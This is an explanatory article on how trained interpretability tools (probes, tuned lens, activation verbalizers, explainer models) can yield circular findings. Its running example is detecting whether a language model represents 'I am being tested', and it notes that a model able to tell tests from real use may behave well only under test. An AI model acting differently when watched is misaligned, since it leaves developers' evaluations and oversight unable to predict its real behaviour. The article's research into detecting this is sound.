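# Circularity in interpretability tools trained on the answers researchers expect

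## How trained interpretability tools work and where their labels come from

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. The inside of a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of very large arrays of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore build tools to translate the numbers, and they use machine learning to train many of these tools. They show the tool many internal states, each paired with the correct answer, and adjust it until it produces those answers itself.

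The correct answers, or labels, may come from a researcher, a dataset, another AI model or an older interpretability method. Whatever supplies them is the *label source*. When the labels follow the researcher's own idea of what the model is doing, the trained tool may produce a circular finding, one that repeats that idea whether or not it is true of the model.

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes each layer as adding two updates to the vector. One comes from an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a small network that transforms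 the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vector at one layer for one token is an *activation*. The *target model* is the model whose activations a researcher wants to read.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a target model represents the fact "I am being tested". Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave with real users, and a model that can tell the two situations apart may behave well only in the test. Asking the model "Does this look like a test?" would itself hint that a test is going on, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The researcher therefore examines the model's activations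 instead. But researchers cannot check such measurements against the truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Any label for "being tested" is therefore a proxy.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and outputs a label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to see what the individual layers of a network contribute. For a yes-or-no property, a common choice is logistic regression. Given an activation *h*, the probe computes

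*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] over the labelled examples, where *y* is 1 for "tested" and 0 for "not tested". The target model itself does not change.

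*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe's training set as a list of inputs, each annotated with a property. The researcher then runs those inputs through the target model to get the activations. Each label therefore describes the input and would be the same for any other target model.

Researchers have labelled "being tested" in several ways. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), the standard way is to label prompts by their source. Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three collections of exam-style questions for scoring models, count as evaluation. Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with a chatbot, count as ordinary use. The people who compiled those collections in effect wrote the labels, though they didn't compile them for this purpose.

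In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) instead use 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work. One prompt in each pair contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", so the labels come from the researchers' choice of words. Rather than fit a regression, they average the differences between the activations for the two prompts and use the resulting direction as the probe. A new activation's score is how far it points in that direction.

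Nguyen and colleagues also use averaged differences, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated part of their training material. In one of their pairs, the prompt asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. The reply is "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and they take the activation from the reply. They balanced the answer letters A and B across each dataset so that the letter could not predict the label.

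### The tuned lens

The tuned lens does not require anyone to write labels. It builds on the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the last layer. This produces a guess at the next token part-way through the computation, but the guess can be poor because layers encode information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a learned correction for each layer. The tuned lens first passes the activation *h* from layer *ℓ* through an affine map, *A*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It then applies the model's own final step and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

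Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's output and the target model's final-layer output distribution. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The labels therefore come from the target model. Belrose and colleagues consider this an advantage over probes trained on outside labels, because the training gives the lens no incentive to learn anything beyond what the model has learned.

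To look for the thought "I am being tested", a researcher would run the target model on a suspicious prompt and check the tool's output at each layer for tokens such as "test" or "evaluation". The researcher uses the hypothesis only after the tool is trained, to decide which tokens count as a sign of that thought.

But the lens does have a built-in expected answer, the model's final output. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble that output. If the target model represents a test but is about to write an ordinary word, the training objective rewards the lens for showing that word.

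### Activation verbalizers

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it or answers questions about it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) divides these tools into those that need training and those that do not.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no training. The researcher runs the target model on a text and copies one activation. The researcher then starts a second run on a different prompt, written to draw out the information and containing a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the copied activation replaces the placeholder's activation, and the run continues as usual. For example, if the second prompt is "Tell me facts about X" and the copied activation replaces the one for X, the model should go on to describe whatever the copied activation represents. *Do Activation Verbalization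 Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains that no training is needed if the same model does both runs, but that researchers using two different models must first fit an affine map between their activations.

Patchscopes uses no labels, but the researcher's expectations can still influence the result through the second prompt. "Is the assistant in situation X being tested?" names the hypothesis, unlike the more open "Describe the situation X". Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the layers after the replacement can add information that the copied activation did not contain. This is a concern for questions about tests because any large language model has plenty of general knowledge about them.

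Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train the verbalizer instead. They had o1-preview, a model from OpenAI, write three things: instructions for an assistant (to talk like a pirate, say), conversations to go with the instructions, and questions and answers about how the assistant behaves. They ran the target model on the instructions and conversations and stored the activations. Then they fine-tuned a second language model to maximise

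log *p*(answer | activations, question)

which is to say, to make the prepared answer as probable as possible given the activations and the question. One shortcut was obvious from the start. If the activations include those of the instruction itself, the verbalizer can simply read the word "pirate" off them. Pan and colleagues counter this by masking the activations of the instruction, so that the verbalizer has to work from what the rest of the conversation has absorbed.

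The same recipe for "I am being tested" would begin with an instruction such as "You are taking part in a safety evaluation". The question might be "What does the assistant take its situation to be?", and the prepared answer might be "It takes itself to be in a test". The model that writes this answer works only from the instruction, with no data from inside the target model. The label rests on the assumption that a model that reads about a test also represents itself as being tested.

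*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) later widened the training mix to include yes-or-no questions about texts and the prediction of neighbouring text, and calls the resulting tool an activation oracle. Even with more varied training, an answer may reflect the oracle's own knowledge rather than the target model's. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of a target model that has noticed various things about a user but has not concluded from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on user demographics might draw that conclusion itself. Similarly, an oracle could infer from a stiff, exam-like prompt that a test is under way, even if the target model had not.

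### Explainer models

An explainer model gets its labels from existing interpretability methods. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the existing method as a procedure *T*, which takes a target model *M* and a question *q* and returns an explanation. They then fine-tune a language model to give the same explanation when it receives the question, minimising

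−log *p*(*E* = *T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*)

averaged over many questions, where *E* is the explainer's output.

Some of their questions ask what kind of text activates a particular direction among the target model's activations. The explainer receives the direction as if it were a token and outputs a short description. The training answers for these questions come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a few simple parts from a large learned stock. Automated labelling produces descriptions of this kind from texts on which the direction is active. Other questions ask how the target model's output changes if someone replaces one of its activations with one from a different input, or deletes part of the input. For those questions *T* is an experiment, and the training answer is what the target model did.

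The source of a label matters for a concept such as "I am being tested". If a direction is active mostly on exam questions, an automated labeller might well describe it as "evaluation and testing". An explainer trained on that label would learn to repeat it, and to confuse a text that looks like a test with a model that represents being in one. Expectations are less likely to influence a deletion experiment, in which the researcher removes the sentence that mentions an evaluation and records whether the model's answer changes. The resulting label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it records only whether the sentence made a difference, and the researcher still has to work out why.

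### What the labels decide

Labels determine which answers a tool can give. A probe with the classes "tested" and "not tested" will sort every activation into one of the two, even when the model represents only "this is a multiple-choice question". Ghandeharioun and colleagues list the need to define classes in advance among the drawbacks of probing, since this is difficult when nobody knows the right categories. LatentQA allows open-ended answers, but a verbalizer still learns from its training examples what kind of answer to give, and one trained on many descriptions of tests may produce such descriptions too readily.

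The labels often also determine which surface cues a tool can use. A probe learns to respond to anything in the activations that predicts the label, and Devbunova observes that benchmark prompts tend to have rigid templates and a neutral style, while real users write conversationally. The benchmark questions in her data had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the raw chat messages, so she matched the lengths before training. Otherwise, a probe could have separated many of the prompts by length alone. Lettered answer options are harder to remove because they are part of what makes a multiple-choice benchmark recognisable. Heidari and colleagues avoid format differences by using paired prompts that look alike, but the word "evaluator" appears in only one prompt of each pair, and a probe may be detecting that word.

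Researchers accept this because supervised tools are convenient. They output a probability or a sentence that addresses the researcher's question, whereas a sparse autoencoder returns directions that a person or another model must interpret. Supervised tools are also easy to score, because researchers can hold back some of the labelled examples, run the tool on them and count the correct answers. Probes need very little compute to run. Anthropic hopes that activation oracles can serve as probes "on demand", where the researcher only has to write down the question.

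Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that researchers can train supervised tools only on data where they can already find out what the activations encode. This keeps the training data narrow, so much depends on how well the tools generalise. Their alternative is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer trained together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description.

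The objection is especially hard to answer for the label "I am being tested", because researchers do not know whether the target model took a given prompt for a test. They do know whether a film review is positive and which persona they told a model to adopt, so they can train a verbalizer on either. For testing, they can train the tool on questions they can answer and trust it to generalize to this one, or they can label the prompts with their own best guess and train it on those labels.

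## What makes a result circular

A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For a hypothesis *H* and a result *E*, the likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis *H* after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however good the result looks. A circular result has a ratio at or near 1 because the researchers' expectations, built into the tool or its grading, would have produced the result even if *H* were false.

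Suppose *H* is the hypothesis that a target model represents being tested, and a researcher gives it a 50% chance. The researcher trains a probe on exam questions and chat messages, and the probe scores 95% on new prompts. If *H* is true, the probability of a score that high might be 0.90. But exam questions and chat messages also differ in wording, which is enough to separate them, so the probability might be 0.85 even if *H* is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so the 50% should rise only to about 51%.

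Suppose the researcher first rewrites the prompts so that their wording no longer reveals the class, and the probe still scores 95%. If this control cuts the probability of that score when *H* is false from 0.85 to 0.10, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability of *H* rises from 50% to 90%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the real ones exactly. But they show why a researcher may learn much more by finding out how the probe would have scored if *H* were false than by raising its accuracy from 95% to 99%.

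Some people avoid assigning a starting probability to a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, the view that statisticians should report only how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. On that view too, a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence for either hypothesis. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, raises a more difficult objection, which is that anyone who keeps trying can easily find a hypothesis that fits the data much better than its rival. A high ratio therefore does not prove that the test was hard to pass.

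Interpretability researchers can choose which layer, token and set of prompts to test. Suppose that with the control in place, each layer has a 0.10 chance of a high score when *H* is false, and the researcher tries twenty layers and reports the best. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one high score would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.88, which is worse than having no control. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the real figure would be lower, but *E* still has to be "the best of twenty layers scored 95%" because that is the result the researcher observed.

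### Four routes to the expected answer

When *H* is false, a tool can still give the expected answer in four ways.

A result can be circular because the tool could not have given any other answer. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues explain that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points perfectly, even if all the points come from the same distribution. Activations have thousands of dimensions. A regression fitted to the 32 prompts that Heidari and colleagues used would therefore separate them under almost any labelling, so a perfect score on those same prompts would mean nothing. Scoring the regression on new prompts solves this problem, but new prompts do not help with a verbalizer that has learned to describe every prompt as a test, because it would describe the new ones the same way.

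The labels may follow a surface cue. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a toy dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates for all of them could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and no example in the dataset can show which. Holding back a fifth of the examples for testing would not help, because those examples have the same flaw.

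The tool may answer from its own knowledge, like the activation oracle that infers a user is Irish when the target model has not. Testing on new users does not rule this out, because the oracle's general knowledge applies to them too. A large probe with a lot of training data can do something similar by learning the task itself and using the activations only as a record of the input text.

Finally, the grader may also be the source of the training labels. Suppose one language model writes the descriptions used to train a verbalizer and later grades the verbalizer's output. If it mistakes exam-like formatting for a belief about being tested, it will make the same mistake in both roles and give full marks to a verbalizer that has learned it.

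A control for one of these sources of circularity can leave the others in place. For example, matching the wording of the prompts doesn't correct for a grader that agrees with the labels because it generated them.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain researchers ran into a related problem some years earlier and called it double dipping. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually pick out the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying and analyse only those. Double dipping means using the same data for both steps. Noise partly determines which voxels are picked, so the noise in those voxels tends to favour the hypothesis.

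Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They tried to work out from the scans which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgment the person was making. They selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It scored above 90% on both questions, and it did about as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

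The analysis split the data into training and test runs, but it had already used both to select the voxels, so the test was not independent. When the voxels were selected on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgment task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis had given equally impressive results for the task and the kind of object, although only the second reflected a real effect.

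Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since some claims did not depend on the circular analysis and some distortions may have been small.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Measurement error limits such correlations to the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for brain scans, even a perfect relationship should appear as a correlation of about 0.74. Vul and colleagues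 asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated the correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the personality score and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

Vul and colleagues illustrated the problem by comparing the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks that correlated most strongly with the temperature and reported an average correlation of −0.87, which is no guide to future prices. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the brain correlations were inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small study, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so the reported correlations are bound to be large.

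Vul and colleagues recommend selecting on one half of the data and measuring on the other. Interpretability researchers can do the same when they choose a layer, a direction or a version of a tool by how well it gives the expected answer. But using independent data removes only the effect of noise. If exam formatting reveals the labels in one half of the prompts, it will also reveal them in the other half.

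Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a kind of circularity closer to that of interpretability tools trained on expected answers. It occurs when researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test their hypothesis against a model built from known facts. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade, and proposes building those benchmark models and requiring a discovery to beat them. For a probe, the equivalent benchmark would be a classifier given only the wording of the prompt.

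### Information in the text and in the activations

A classifier that reads the prompt sets a difficult standard, because in one sense no probe can beat it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached this conclusion by asking what probing measures. Their answer is mutual information. For a label *T* and activations *R*, it is

*I*(*T*; *R*) = Ent(*T*) − Ent(*T* | *R*)

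where Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label.

A target model computes its activations from the input text *S*, and a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, establishes that processing can lose information about the label but cannot add any:

*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *R*)

If no two texts produce the same activations, the text can in principle be recovered from them. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, regardless of what the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the model.

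Earlier work assumed that different prompts produce different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the standard design of today's language models, with exceptions that have probability zero under ordinary random initialisation and training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that gave the same activation, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. The proof does not cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory.

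If the text of a prompt determines whether it came from an exam collection or a chat log, then the model's activations on it determine this too. A powerful enough probe with enough data will find the label whether or not the model represents a test. The probability of success is close to 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1, and the probe's success is very weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

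Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that a probe's failure does not show that the information is absent. A probe's expected loss on new examples can never be lower than the true uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Subtracting the loss from Ent(*T*) therefore gives a minimum for the mutual information, and a better probe gives a higher minimum. They argued that researchers should always use the best probe available, against the common advice to prefer simple ones.

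Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this theory leaves out how easily a probe can extract information. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using activations from BERT, an early language model from Google. For comparison, they trained probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish it did worse, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. In theory that is impossible, since BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to limited training data, arguing that the information was there but the probe had too few examples to learn to extract it. They suggested that future work should measure how easy information is to extract.

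A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a way to do so. Imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next, larger batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels and *t*<sub>1</sub> examples in the first batch, the total cost is

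*t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(labels in batch *i* + 1)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* batches. If the activations present the label clearly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later batches cost little. If the probe has to memorise the labels, it learns slowly and the total is high.

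Voita and Titov tried this on part-of-speech tags and on tags chosen at random for each word. At the lowest layer of ELMo, another early language model, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy alone ELMo seemed to represent the random tags better. The description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, the random tags had the higher accuracy eight times but never had the shorter description length.

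Ease of extraction matters because the target model's later layers can use only what they can extract, and they cannot run an arbitrarily powerful probe on their input. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for this kind of limit by measuring information relative to an agent that learns from limited data. The data-processing inequality no longer holds for such an agent, because processing can make more of the information in the input available to it without adding any.

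Measuring description length answers the claim that probing can reveal nothing about a model, and it helps detect a probe that has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. It is much less useful for ruling out surface cues. Exam formatting is easy to extract, so a short description length for "tested" could mean only that the model represents lettered answer options clearly.

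### Explanations that fit equally well

The choice between "being tested" and "exam format" is an example of a wider problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotional content. They had tested so many voxels that some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of AI models has produced similar spurious findings, including apparently significant ones in a BERT with random weights. It distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong.

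An interpretability result can go wrong in four ways. The first is estimation error, in which a different sample or random seed would have changed the result, or nobody corrected for the number of tests. The second is misspecification, in which even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a yes-or-no probe might fit badly if the model represents degrees of suspicion. The third is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

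A single sentence can easily claim more than a result supports. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. The result justifies saying that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

*The Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four, because better statistics cannot remove it. It defines the problem by treating an explanation *e* as a simplified stand-in for the model and comparing their answers to a set of questions:

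*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the model's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

*D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted candidates has the lowest *L*.

A tiny network shows how this can fail. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. According to one explanation, the output depends only on *A*. According to another, it depends only on *B*, and according to a third, it depends on both. All three predict the output correctly for both inputs. Preferring simpler explanations rules out the third, which is correct, and leaves the other two tied. But if a researcher sets *A* to 1 by hand while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, and the *B*-only explanation wrongly predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the *A*-only explanation in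 the same way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the ambiguity in this network to redundant causes. For probes, it cites underspecification, meaning that many predictors fit the same training data, and it recommends narrowing the permitted explanations, for instance by limiting the probe's size. Limiting the size helps prevent memorisation, but it may not help separate "being tested" from "exam format", since a small probe can detect either and the format may well be the simpler of the two. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no method can recover separately from data in which the two always change together.

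A new kind of question can help separate explanations that fit equally well. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Another thousand exam questions and chat messages would rule out neither explanation, but a casual message that the model has good reason to take for a test could rule out one of them.

### Why training on labels is not circular in itself

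A trained tool can fail, which gives researchers who train tools on labels a good reply to the charge of circularity. The labels determine what the tool learns to output for its training examples, but not whether the activations for new prompts will lead to the right outputs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the judgment task with the correct labels throughout, and its accuracy still fell to chance once they had selected the voxels properly. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, meaning that some targeted test could in principle prove them wrong. The claim that a probe can read a label from a layer meets that standard once someone sets aside data to test it.

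The reply is correct, so circularity is a property of a particular result, not of a training method. How much a failure would count against *H* depends on the same two probabilities as before. In the example at the start, the probe had a 0.10 chance of falling short if *H* was true and a 0.15 chance if *H* was false, so falling short would lower the researcher's confidence in *H* only from 50% to 40%. With the control for wording, the second probability rises to 0.90, and the same failure would lower that confidence from 50% to 10%.

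A probe's failure is most directly evidence that this type of probe, with this amount of training data, cannot extract the label from this layer. It also suggests that the property is not easy to extract there. It does not refute the hypothesis that the model represents the property, because a better probe, or the same probe at another layer, might succeed.

The labels may also be wrong about the model. Suppose a target model classifies half of the exam questions as tests and the other half as homework questions from a student. It classifies none of the chat messages as tests. A probe that matched the model's classifications perfectly would score 75% on an equal mix of exam questions and chat messages, because the labels mark every exam question as a test. A probe that detected only the exam format could score 100%. A researcher who chose between the probes by held-out accuracy would discard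 the one that was right about the model.

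## Controls with shuffled labels, random directions and untrained networks

A probe's accuracy on new examples means little without an estimate of how accurate it would be if the target model contributed nothing. Researchers can get this estimate by removing whatever the result is supposed to depend on and repeating the analysis. They can randomise the labels, fix parts of the tool at random values, or replace the target model with an untrained copy. If the score stays as high, it didn't depend on what they removed.

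### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known control of this kind. Probes on language models were scoring very well on grammar, but it was unclear whether the models represented the grammar or the probes had learned it themselves.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. A probe receives the activation for each word in a sentence and predicts which of 45 tags, such as "noun" or "verb", the word should get. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave each occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence. They drew the tags in roughly the proportions in which the real ones occur. Then they trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the random tags, tested it on new sentences, and computed

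selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A random tag has nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training data. This makes the control task a stricter control than shuffling the labels across all examples. After that kind of shuffle, nothing the probe memorises helps with new sentences, so its accuracy falls to chance no matter how much it can memorise.

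On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so it could have memorised the real tags, though its low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, in which the probe links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer did better on the control (93.0%) than on the grammatical task (92.3%).

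The most popular way to constrain a probe at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs and units during training. Dropout did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better. Accuracy on part-of-speech tags barely changed, at 97.2%, while accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%.

The control also affected the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memorised words.

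### Control accuracy depends on the model too

If some layers make words easier to recognise, control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared two ordinary probes with a method in which GPT-2 does the tagging itself. For this method, they kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to steer it towards the right tag. They then repeated everything on a GPT-2 with its weights reset to random values.

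| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on random tags was lower on the untrained network than on the trained one for all three methods, so it doesn't measure only a method's own capacity to memorise. The two controls also give conflicting results for prompting. On the trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. But on the untrained network its accuracy is barely above the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

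Li and colleagues trust the second result and consider prompting to be the better probe. However, prompting works through the network it examines, and they acknowledge that random weights may prevent the prefix from learning anything. Prompting's low score on the untrained network may therefore be a poor measure of how much the prefix can learn with a trained one. Selectivity is safest for comparing two probes on the same layer of the same model. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may only mean that one of them makes words easier to recognise.

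### Probing untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a language-model version of the dead salmon experiment. The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a probe on these averages to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe beat chance on held-out sentences even though the network had not been trained. Several activation components also correlated with sentiment at *p* < 0.05, though these correlations would probably disappear after correcting for the number of tests.

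The activations of a network with random weights still contain information about the input text. A review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn to use the difference. Above-chance accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a trained model learned to represent sentiment.

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher records the probe's score on the trained network, *T*<sub>obs</sub>, then reinitialises the network *B* times, training and scoring a new probe each time. The *p*-value is

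*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least *T*<sub>obs</sub>) / (*B* + 1)

With *B* random networks, *p* cannot be lower than 1/(*B* + 1), because the trained network counts as one of the draws. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

With 100 random networks and 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the usual threshold of 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks therefore matched or beat the trained one at each layer. The gap between the trained and random networks widened towards the later layers. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones.

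This does not show that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. As *The Dead Salmons* points out, much of that information is already in the vectors that represent individual words and survives random layers. The test measures what training added, but a trained model may well also use information that was there from the start.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. This time the random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant,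 so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

The limit on the *p*-value matters most when each draw takes a lot of compute. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how fine-tuning changes which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B are active together. They fine-tuned the model four times with different random seeds. The original model differed from the fine-tuned copies by 17.8 standard deviations more than the copies typically differed from one another. But they prove that, under the assumption that the original could have been just another run, *k* runs cannot give a *p*-value below 1/(*k* + 1), so the minimum for four runs is 0.2. Comparing the four runs in pairs gives six distances but does not lower this limit. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on the size of the effect and on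 a replication in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Sparse autoencoders and random directions

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z*<sub>*j*</sub> *d*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *d*<sub>*j*</sub> are the directions, *b* is a constant vector, and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> are strengths, nearly all of them zero. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder stores the directions. Training needs no labels, because it only rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions. The labels are automated descriptions of each direction, added after training. A language model uses each description to predict which of a set of new texts activate the direction, and the accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

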